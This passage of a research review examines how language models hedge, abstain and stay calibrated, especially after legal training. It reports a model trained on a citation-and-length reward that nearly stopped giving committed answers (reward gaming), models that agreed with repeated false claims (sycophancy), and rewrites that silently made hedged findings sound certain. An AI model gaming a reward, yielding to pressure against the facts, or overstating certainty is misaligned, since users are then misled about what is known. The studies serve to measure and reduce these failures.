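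Legal opinions mix the two uses. Someone asked South Korea's National Fire Agency whether a sports centre could leave its corridors and toilets out of the floor area when calculating its capacity. The agency's reply uses "it is judged that", a mild hedge that presents the answer as the agency's reading of the law, followed by "can", which gives permission. But a lawyer who writes "a court may find that the landlord has waived this right" is unsure what the court will do.

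Counting the word "may" can give a misleading measure of hedging after legal training, because "may" can grant permission as well as express doubt. Suppose a model uses "may" in 4 of every 100 sentences before the training, always to express doubt, and in 12 of every 100 afterwards, 10 of them to grant permission. The count would triple even though hedging had halved. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of words of obligation, acknowledges this problem and doesn't assume that every word it counts expresses an obligation.

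Even real expressions of doubt vary a lot by field. Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty*, labelled uncertainty cues in biology papers, Wikipedia articles and news, leaving out uses that expressed no uncertainty. Their counts give these rates per 100 sentences:

| Cue | Biology abstracts | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
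| "suggest" | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "if" (stating a condition) | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The study included no legal text and didn't label words of duty or permission, so it gives no estimate of how many uses of "may" in legal text are hedges. But it shows how much the hedging habits a model copies could differ from field to field.

A model can also be confident that a point of law is unsettled. "Courts disagree about this" may be the right answer, but a hedge counter would still count it as doubt. Researchers comparing legal answers with answers on other subjects therefore need to work out what each hedge applies to.

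### Fire-safety questions with a document missing

Abstention is easier to count than hedging. Chae and colleagues built a benchmark called SearchFireSafety from South Korean fire-safety law, in which a general rule often leaves the details to another document. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked documents, then removed badly formatted questions, 1,076 that were answerable from the first document alone, and 58 that were unanswerable even with both. This left 3,395 questions.

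In one example, the question is how to measure a building's "floor area" when deciding whether a floor is windowless. The decree on windowless floors refers to a building decree, which defines the area by the centrelines of the walls. A model given both decrees should choose the centreline definition, while a model given only the first should choose the option that the question can't be answered. The prompt told models to rely only on the documents and to choose that option if the answer wasn't there.

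| Model | Right with no documents | Right with both | Wrongly abstained with both | Correctly abstained with one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 8.1% | 52.3% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 5.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 5.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 4.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 13.4% | 72.1% |

Qwen3-32B did best when it had both documents, but GPT-4o abstained correctly far more often when one was missing. If a document were missing for just one question in twenty, GPT-4o would already do better overall. It also chose a wrong answer only 1.3% of the time when it had both documents, compared with 9.5% for Qwen3-32B. (GPT-4o did write the questions, which may have helped it.)

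Chae and colleagues then continued pretraining both Qwen3 models on legal text. Accuracy rose when the models were given no documents and when they were given both. When one document was missing, both models correctly abstained less often. The researchers call this drop marked, but their discussion doesn't give its size. They conclude that legal training makes a model more fluent and more committed to its answers, but less well calibrated under uncertainty.

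The drop is fairly convincing because it appeared in two models with quite different training settings, though the explanation for it is less certain. The researchers heavily adapted all of the main layers in the 8B model, but lightly adapted only two components of the attention layers in the 32B model.

The models may simply have remembered more law. Even before legal training, they could answer more than half of the questions without documents, and the training improved this. A model that remembers the centreline definition might choose it even when the building decree is missing. SearchFireSafety counts this as a failure because the model should have relied on the documents. That rule is sensible for a legal tool because laws change (South Korea reorganised its fire-safety code in 2022), but a correct answer from memory is much less worrying than an invented one. The published results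 don't show which failures were recalled and which were invented.

A statute never shows a reader declining to answer because the next document is missing. The training may also have weakened the models' habit of following instructions, and abstaining in this test depends on following an instruction to abstain. Chae and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't continue pretraining on a similar amount of non-legal text.

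### Legal examples that include missing answers

Demir's study suggests that legal training can make abstention more accurate if the training data includes unanswerable questions. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions in which a court cites an earlier case. The model has to pick the earlier case's holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

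When no holding was right, six generative models not specialised in law still chose one between 38% and 86% of the time. Legal training therefore isn't needed to explain overcommitment.

Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 other questions of the same kind. One version learned from the right answers and another from the probabilities of Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option and doesn't write text. AUROC here measures how well the probability given to "none" separates questions with no right holding from the rest.

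| Qwen3-8B | Correctly abstained | Wrongly abstained | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before legal fine-tuning | 78.2% | 58.1% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 68.8% | 24.6% | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the right answers | 61.9% | 7.2% | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Training on the right answers reduced correct abstentions by 16 percentage points, which on its own would look like the harm that Chae and colleagues found. But wrong abstentions fell by 51 points, and the model became much better at recognising when the right holding was missing. Before training, it had chosen "none" for most questions of either kind. (Demir trained each version only once, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.)

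A fall in correct abstentions on SearchFireSafety could mean that a model has become worse at noticing missing evidence, or that it notices just as well but now needs more doubt before it abstains. In the second case, a developer could largely fix the problem by changing the threshold for abstaining. To find out which happened, Chae and colleagues would need to compare the probability their models gave to "can't be answered" with and without the second document.

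The untrained Qwen3-8B also behaved differently in the two studies, wrongly abstaining on 58% of the answerable questions about American case law but on under 6% of those about Korean fire safety when it had both documents. The studies differed in language and in how they determined the model's choice, so subject alone can't explain the gap. Still, a model's abstention rate on one legal test is a poor guide to its rate on another.

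How much abstention a lawyer should want depends on the cost of a mistake, as in the earlier scoring rule. Demir tested a simple safeguard that accepts an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second, cheaper model agrees. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while needless referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs *k* times as much as a needless referral, the safeguard is worthwhile when

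$$9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0$$

which means when *k* is more than about 1.1. Few lawyers would put it that low.

### Rewarding a model for sounding like a lawyer

Legal training can also leave a model giving almost no answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained Qwen3-8B with a bad reward to see what would happen. The model wrote eight responses to each legal question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average on

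$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

Here *c* is the number of citations, *l* the number of legal terms and *w* the number of words. The tildes mean that each count is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three in either direction. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, or whether there is one.

The researchers tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 LegalBench tasks. They prompted it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

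| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a committed answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right, out of those it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The trained model gave no committed answers on eight of the 16 tasks. Its higher accuracy when it did answer is based on only about 35 answers, so it might be due to chance.

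Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but they also point out a much simpler explanation, which is that the limit of 256 tokens per response may have cut off the answer, since it had to come last. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which wouldn't fit within that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or reached the limit before it could answer.

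One printed example fits either explanation. When asked about a clause in a consumer contract, the original model replied "Answer: Yes", which was right. The trained model wrote 203 words about what happens when part of a contract is invalid and never answered the question. The excerpt Sahoo and Shenk print contains no hedges and sounds quite confident. Such a response doesn't tell the reader that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so it isn't an abstention in the useful sense.

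Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under such a reward. The proof is weaker than it might seem, because two long responses with the same citations, legal terms and length earn the same reward whether or not they end with an answer. The reward gives the model no reason to answer, but it penalises answering only when the answer shortens the response or displaces text that would have earned reward.

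Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would help settle the matter, as the researchers suggest. Developers could also avoid the problem by asking for the answer first, capping the reward for length and adding a reward for correctness. The correctness reward would have to be fairly large to make short correct answers competitive, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

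The experiment is useful mainly as a warning about rewarding style. It doesn't show that legal training makes a model more tentative, because it involved one model and one training run, and Sahoo and Shenk counted legal terms and citations but not hedges.

### Legal pretraining and ranking mistakes

Evidence from an older kind of model suggests that more legal text does not always make a model's confidence less useful, contrary to what *Beyond Case Law* might imply. Santosh and Chowdhury (2025), in *Fairness Beyond Performance*, studied small models that label court cases without writing any text. The cases came from the European Court of Human Rights and the highest courts of the United States, Switzerland and China. For the Swiss cases, for example, the models predicted whether the court would approve or dismiss a request.

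The researchers took general models and models further pretrained on legal text, fine-tuned both on the same cases, and compared them. One of their measures is 1 − AUROC, so 0% is perfect and 50% is chance.

| Swiss cases | General model | With legal pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Public law | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| Penal law | 21.6% | 20.2% |
| Social law | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| Civil law | 24.9% | 18.5% |

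Legal pretraining helped in all four areas. Santosh and Chowdhury say it consistently improved reliability, but their results include a few exceptions. In human rights cases, for instance, this measure got worse for applicants aged 35 or under (from 23.1% to 25.9%) and over 65 (from 17.9% to 20.7%).

Even after legal pretraining, the model's confidence separated right from wrong predictions much less well in public law than in civil law. A lawyer who came to rely on the model's confidence in contract disputes could easily trust it too much in a tax case.

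The study's other main measure is less suitable for comparing groups because it seems to grow with the number of cases. For the Chinese cases, the score was 1,887 for men and 151 for women, where lower is better. Santosh and Chowdhury take this as a sign of poor calibration for men. But men made up 92% of the training cases, which could account for nearly all of the gap. The two groups were also almost equal on the reversed AUROC.

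These results are compatible with those of Chae and colleagues. Santosh and Chowdhury's models always made a prediction, and any abstention would have come from a threshold set outside the model. Legal pretraining could make a model's confidence more informative while also making a text-generating model less likely to act on it, but nobody has tested both effects in the same model.

### Personality scores after reading court cases

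To attribute an effect to legal text, researchers need to compare legal text with other text. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) did this for personality in *Experiences Build Characters*, though they didn't measure hedging. They continued pretraining Llama-3-8B separately on 11 collections of text, including US court cases, classic literature and biomedical papers, using about 69 million tokens each time. They then gave every version a 1,000-item questionnaire based on the Big Five personality traits. The table shows the trait scores and accuracy on the law questions in MMLU.

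| Text used for further training | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Law accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 | 73.9% |
| Court cases | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 70.2% |
| Court cases and philosophy | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 | 72.7% |
| Technical forums and code | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 | 74.0% |

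The model trained only on court cases had the lowest openness and agreeableness of all the versions. The version trained on court cases and philosophy had exactly the same openness as the original model, so these results don't show that legal text itself makes a model stern and closed-minded.

Extraversion is the trait most closely related to hedging, because it includes assertiveness. It fell after training on court cases, but it also fell in the other ten versions, so the drop looks like an effect of further training in general. Neuroticism fell in ten of the eleven versions.

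These scores may not measure personality at all. A model that picked answers at random on a five-point scale would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original Llama's averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. Answers to a questionnaire about being talkative or anxious are also weak evidence of whether a model will write "probably" when it is unsure of a date.

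Training on court cases didn't improve the model's accuracy on law questions either. Accuracy fell by almost four points, whereas Chae and colleagues found gains after their legal training. Wang and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining may change a model's style more than its reasoning, which seems plausible for this amount of text.

### Law, training method or specialisation

Of the effects of training on legal text, only those on wording are clearly specific to law. Legal text is full of "may", "shall" and carefully limited claims, and a model that learns to write it will probably use more of them. A higher hedge count after such training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less confident.

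Changes in how often a model answers seem to depend mostly on the training method. Different kinds of legal training made Qwen3-8B abstain less when a document was missing, abstain more selectively when it had seen unanswerable examples, and stop giving committed answers when the reward favoured length. Legal subject matter can't by itself explain these differences. Similarly, when Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic in legal advice, they became sycophantic on other subjects at nearly the same rate.

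Outside law, reinforcement learning can also improve or worsen abstention, depending on the reward. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 model at successive stages of post-training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) instead used a reward aimed at unanswerable questions. As training went on, the model abstained on more of them and got more of the answerable ones right, with only a small increase in needless refusals.

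Overconfidence after specialisation also appears outside law. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B with the general one on two tasks involving medical jargon. The medical version was less accurate and more overconfident on both, particularly where its confidence was high. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but the result resembles what Chae and colleagues report for law.

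Specialised models don't all get worse in the same way. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) adapted three small models to healthcare, finance and law, then tested them on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Gemma-2 2B lost about 6 points after training on healthcare or finance, but about 1 after law. Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after legal training. TruthfulQA doesn't measure hedging or abstention, but these results make it hard to argue that legal text is especially harmful.

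The design of *Experiences Build Characters* would be a good way to separate these causes. Researchers could continue pretraining separate copies of one model on equal amounts of legal, medical and general text, then give each copy the same questions with and without the necessary evidence. They would need to record each copy's final choice and the probability it assigns to abstaining, and have someone read its hedges in context. If the copy trained on general text also abstained less, further pretraining itself would be the likely cause.

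## Whether hedging survives pressure, rewriting and further training

Users may tell a model to be more direct, argue with it, paste its answers into another model or fine-tune it. Any of these could remove hedging that a developer had trained into the model. Researchers have tested all of them in some form, but on other traits or on models that weren't specifically trained to hedge, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

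### Telling a model to drop its character

AI companies train their assistants to have a particular character but publish few details of how they do it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released an open version of the method. Each character starts from a constitution, which here means about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". Training then has two stages:

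1. A larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. Preference training then makes the in-character answers more likely.
2. The model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on these texts.

After training, the model shows the character without seeing the constitution. Maiya and colleagues gave 11 characters to three small models. None resembles epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. The closest is "remorseful", a timid assistant that apologises too much and plays down its skills. It would probably hedge even when it was sure. The "impulsive" character, which jumps to conclusions, is nearly the opposite.

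The researchers tested whether the characters went deeper than role-play by repeating 500 prompts with each of eight added instructions. One told the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer showed. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when the classifier finds more of a character's answers and wrongly includes fewer others.

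Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Activation steering held up well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen2.5 7B. Character training had the highest average scores, and its second stage improved on the first. The paper shows these scores only in a chart.

It does give figures for another test, in which the original model answered first and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". F1 was between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first stage of training and between 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages. The test is relevant to hedging because a conversation may already contain unhedged statements that a model could imitate. However, the classifier only recognised a general manner, so a remorseful model that apologised in every answer could score perfectly even if its apologies had nothing to do with its confidence.

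*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous 2026 manuscript, tested the Qwen versions of these characters against system prompts that contradicted their training. The researchers prompted models trained to be loving, sarcastic or malicious to play each of the three characters. Other models judged which answers to moral dilemmas best fitted each constitution. Training explained 95% of the variation in scores for lovingness and 71% for sarcasm, but only 43% for malice, and a loving prompt undid most of the malicious training.

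The researchers suggest that the loving character lasted because it was consistent with the model's earlier training to be helpful and harmless. If so, hedging could be more fragile. Many models rarely hedge unless asked, and right-or-wrong grading does little to reward it, so an instruction to be direct might return a model to its earlier behavior. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't test hedging.

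Character training also changed traits it didn't target. The model trained to be sarcastic fitted the malicious constitution slightly better than the model trained to be malicious. This link didn't appear when the researchers prompted a model to be sarcastic instead of training it. A developer who trains a model to hedge should therefore check other traits, particularly sycophancy, because a model that learns to sound unsure might also give in to users more easily.

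### Evidence and insistence

A model that changes its answer after an objection isn't necessarily being weak. How far it should change depends on how much more likely the objection was if the answer was wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

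Suppose a model is 60% confident that the imaginary museum opened in 1961, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If users object to wrong answers twice as often as to right ones, one objection should halve the odds to 0.75 to 1, or 43% confidence. If the user instead provides a photograph of an opening ceremony in 1959, which might be 20 times as likely if 1961 is wrong, the model's confidence should fall from 60% to 7%.

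Repeating the objection should leave the model's confidence almost unchanged, because someone who has objected once may well object again whether or not the model is right. If the model treated five repetitions as five independent objections, its confidence would fall to about 4%, lower than after seeing the photograph.

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this kind of repetition on seven models. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). GPT-3.5 agreed with the false statement in 12.3% of its 5,000 responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% (four responses). The other four models stayed below 1.5%.

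GPT-3.5 agreed with 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth. In some conversations it alternated between agreeing and disagreeing, which the researchers call reverberation. It can't have been responding to evidence, because the user never gave any.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 33 increasingly forceful prompts, from mild disagreement to insults. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with falsehoods in 22.2% of its responses, according to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026). That figure is unreliable because the model was often sarcastic, and annotators agreed less about its responses than about any other model's.

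The researchers also showed the models their own false responses in new conversations. *Study* (University of Arizona News, 2026), the university's account, reports that four models corrected all of them. For those models, the pressure of the conversation probably explains the false agreement better than a lack of knowledge does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made only four errors and corrected none of them.

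The models in this study are now old. In more recent tests involving films and novels, a researcher writing in Stuff (2026) found that Claude resisted falsehoods best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researcher's group still wants to find out whether pressure works differently when the discussion involves uncertainty. That case matters most for hedging, because a model should be certain that a square doesn't have five sides, and resisting claims like that shows firmness but not good hedging.

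A nursing exam gives some evidence about less obvious questions. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), researchers challenged four AI systems on all 237 of their answers, in three rounds. The published totals make it possible to work out how often each system changed right and wrong answers after the first challenge:

| | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Accuracy, before → after three rounds |
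|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 27 of 142 (19%) | 53 of 95 (56%) | 60% → 59% |
| GPT-4o | 46 of 166 (28%) | 39 of 71 (55%) | 70% → 60% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 47 of 192 (24%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 56 of 205 (27%) | 19 of 32 (59%) | 86% → 73% |

Because the researchers challenged right and wrong answers alike, a challenge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. Even so, all four systems changed wrong answers two to three times as often as right ones, which suggests that they changed answers more readily when their confidence was lower. But they started with more right answers than wrong ones, so they lost more right answers than they gained. Keeping the answer and adding a hedge would often have been better than replacing it.

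### Passing a hedge through another model

A hedge can also disappear when a model rewrites a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give the example of a radiology report that offered lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase dropped the hedge and attributed the finding to the disease.

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model then compared each original with the new version and judged which sounded more certain. These judgments matched the average human rating better than a typical individual's did, although people agreed with one another only weakly. The table shows how often a text's certainty changed in either direction:

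| | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Most of the models made texts more certain at least 1.5 times as often as they made them less certain. The main exception was Llama, which more often made the radiology sentences less certain. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of its news rewrites, compared with 75% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

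The researchers then had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first pass. For radiology sentences, it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed nearly flat, so repeated rewriting mainly made the texts more certain.

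Instructing the models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty helped somewhat on the scientific texts. The share of changed texts fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but someone reading a single altered text could still be misled about how certain the original was. Belem and colleagues didn't try the instructions on the radiology sentences, where the changes built up.

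When a model rewrites a text, it should preserve the writer's hedges whatever its own view of the claims. On the scientific findings, the researchers found almost no relation between whether a model believed a claim and whether it strengthened or weakened it. The new wording therefore reflects neither the writer's doubt nor the model's. The same thing could easily happen when one model summarises an answer that another has carefully hedged.

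### Learning to state unfamiliar facts

Further training can encourage a model to make claims it has little basis for, even when every training example is true. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a respected set of human-written answers, in which an answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" to support a claim about brain cells. A model that has rarely seen this reference may not learn the fact, but it can still learn that good answers include obscure citations.

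To find unfamiliar claims, the researchers looked at the probabilities the model gave to alternative tokens at each position *t* in a claim:

$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - \prod_t \frac{P_t(\text{same meaning})}{P_t(\text{same meaning}) + P_t(\text{contradiction})}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 60% to "1961" and 40% to other years, and there is no uncertainty in the rest of the sentence, the claim's uncertainty is 0.4. Wu and colleagues treated the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the data as unfamiliar. They then fine-tuned one set of models on the original answers and another on the same answers with those claims removed.

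The models were tested on writing biographies and describing obscure subjects. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on all of LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven fields, 50% of the claims in its biographies were true. When it was trained on the data without the unfamiliar claims, 71% were true. The larger Qwen2.5-14B improved less, from 50% to 54%. Truthfulness rose in every combination of model and data, but the answers often became less informative.

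The researchers also tried keeping the original answers and adding a list of the claims the model was unsure of, which hedges without losing detail. They measured the result with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of doubtful claims the model flagged and the share of other claims it did not flag. Flagging at random scores 50%.

After Llama was trained on all of LFRQA, the flags in its biographies scored 69% at identifying claims the model was uncertain about but only 54% at identifying false ones. Even with the best possible cut-off, this measure of uncertainty would have scored only 64% at identifying false claims. Training had taught the model to flag its uncertainty fairly well, but that uncertainty was a poor predictor of its errors.

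In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) measured calibration after further training more directly. They found that open models' calibration became significantly worse after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Their remedy is label smoothing, which trains the model to assign the correct next token a probability slightly below 100%, but it works poorly in some settings.

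*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects the confidence that models state as a number. Fine-tuning generally raised the Brier score on TruthfulQA, by 14.7 points in one setting. A gentler training method reduced that increase to 9.1 points. Some of the rise could come from lower accuracy.

These experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning can harm calibration and truthfulness. None of them began with a model that had already learned to hedge when unsure, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning would undo trained hedging. The closest evidence comes from Chae and colleagues, who found that correct abstentions fell after continued pretraining on legal text.

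### The same question on another day

A model may also vary when nobody has pressured it or changed its training. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports asking chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

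Full Fact's staff scored chatbot responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Their criteria included whether the chatbot gave materially the same answer each time and whether it communicated uncertainty. Many answers were reliable, and chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer. Several chatbots also left out necessary caveats, presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

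Small error rates add up when people ask the same thing repeatedly. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who asks it a question once a day for 70 days has only about a 50% chance of getting the right answer every time. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures this kind of reliability on easy questions. The best model scored 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

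Asking a chatbot the same question every day is much like resampling its answer. If it gives 1961 on some days and 1959 on others, a good hedge would let someone who asked only once know that the answer is uncertain. But the answer can also change because the chatbot or the facts have changed, so day-to-day differences don't always indicate uncertainty.

### Whether the hedges keep their meaning

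A model could keep hedging through all of this while its hedges stopped following its confidence. The studies differ in which of these they can detect:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Wording | Link to confidence or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Whether a classifier recognised the character | General manner | No |
| *Side Effects of Character Training* | How well answers fitted a constitution | General manner | No |
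| Arizona study | Whether models agreed with falsehoods | No | No |
| Nursing exam study | Whether right and wrong answers changed | No | Indirectly |
| Belem and colleagues | Whether a text's certainty changed | Yes | Compared changes with the model's beliefs |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether claims were true and flags were accurate | Flags after the answer | Yes, both |
| Huang and colleagues | Calibration after instruction tuning | No | Accuracy |
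| *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* | Stated confidence after fine-tuning | Numbers only | Accuracy |
| Full Fact | Consistency and communication of uncertainty | Partly | No |

The best evidence that a trained manner lasts comes from character training, which counts as successful when the model behaves the same way in every answer. In direct tests, fine-tuning often made calibration worse.

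Further fine-tuning could leave a model hedging as often as before but no longer where it is unsure, as in the earlier example of medicine and law. A count of hedges can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the model in that example answers 200 questions, half with low confidence and half with high confidence, before and after someone tells it to be direct:

| | Low-confidence answers hedged | High-confidence answers hedged | Total hedges | Share of hedges on low-confidence answers |
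|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 10 | 90 | 89% |
| After an instruction to be direct | 40 | 5 | 45 | 89% |

The instruction halves the number of hedges, but each remaining hedge is as informative as before. The reader needs to be more careful with unhedged answers, since 39% of them are now low-confidence, up from 18%.
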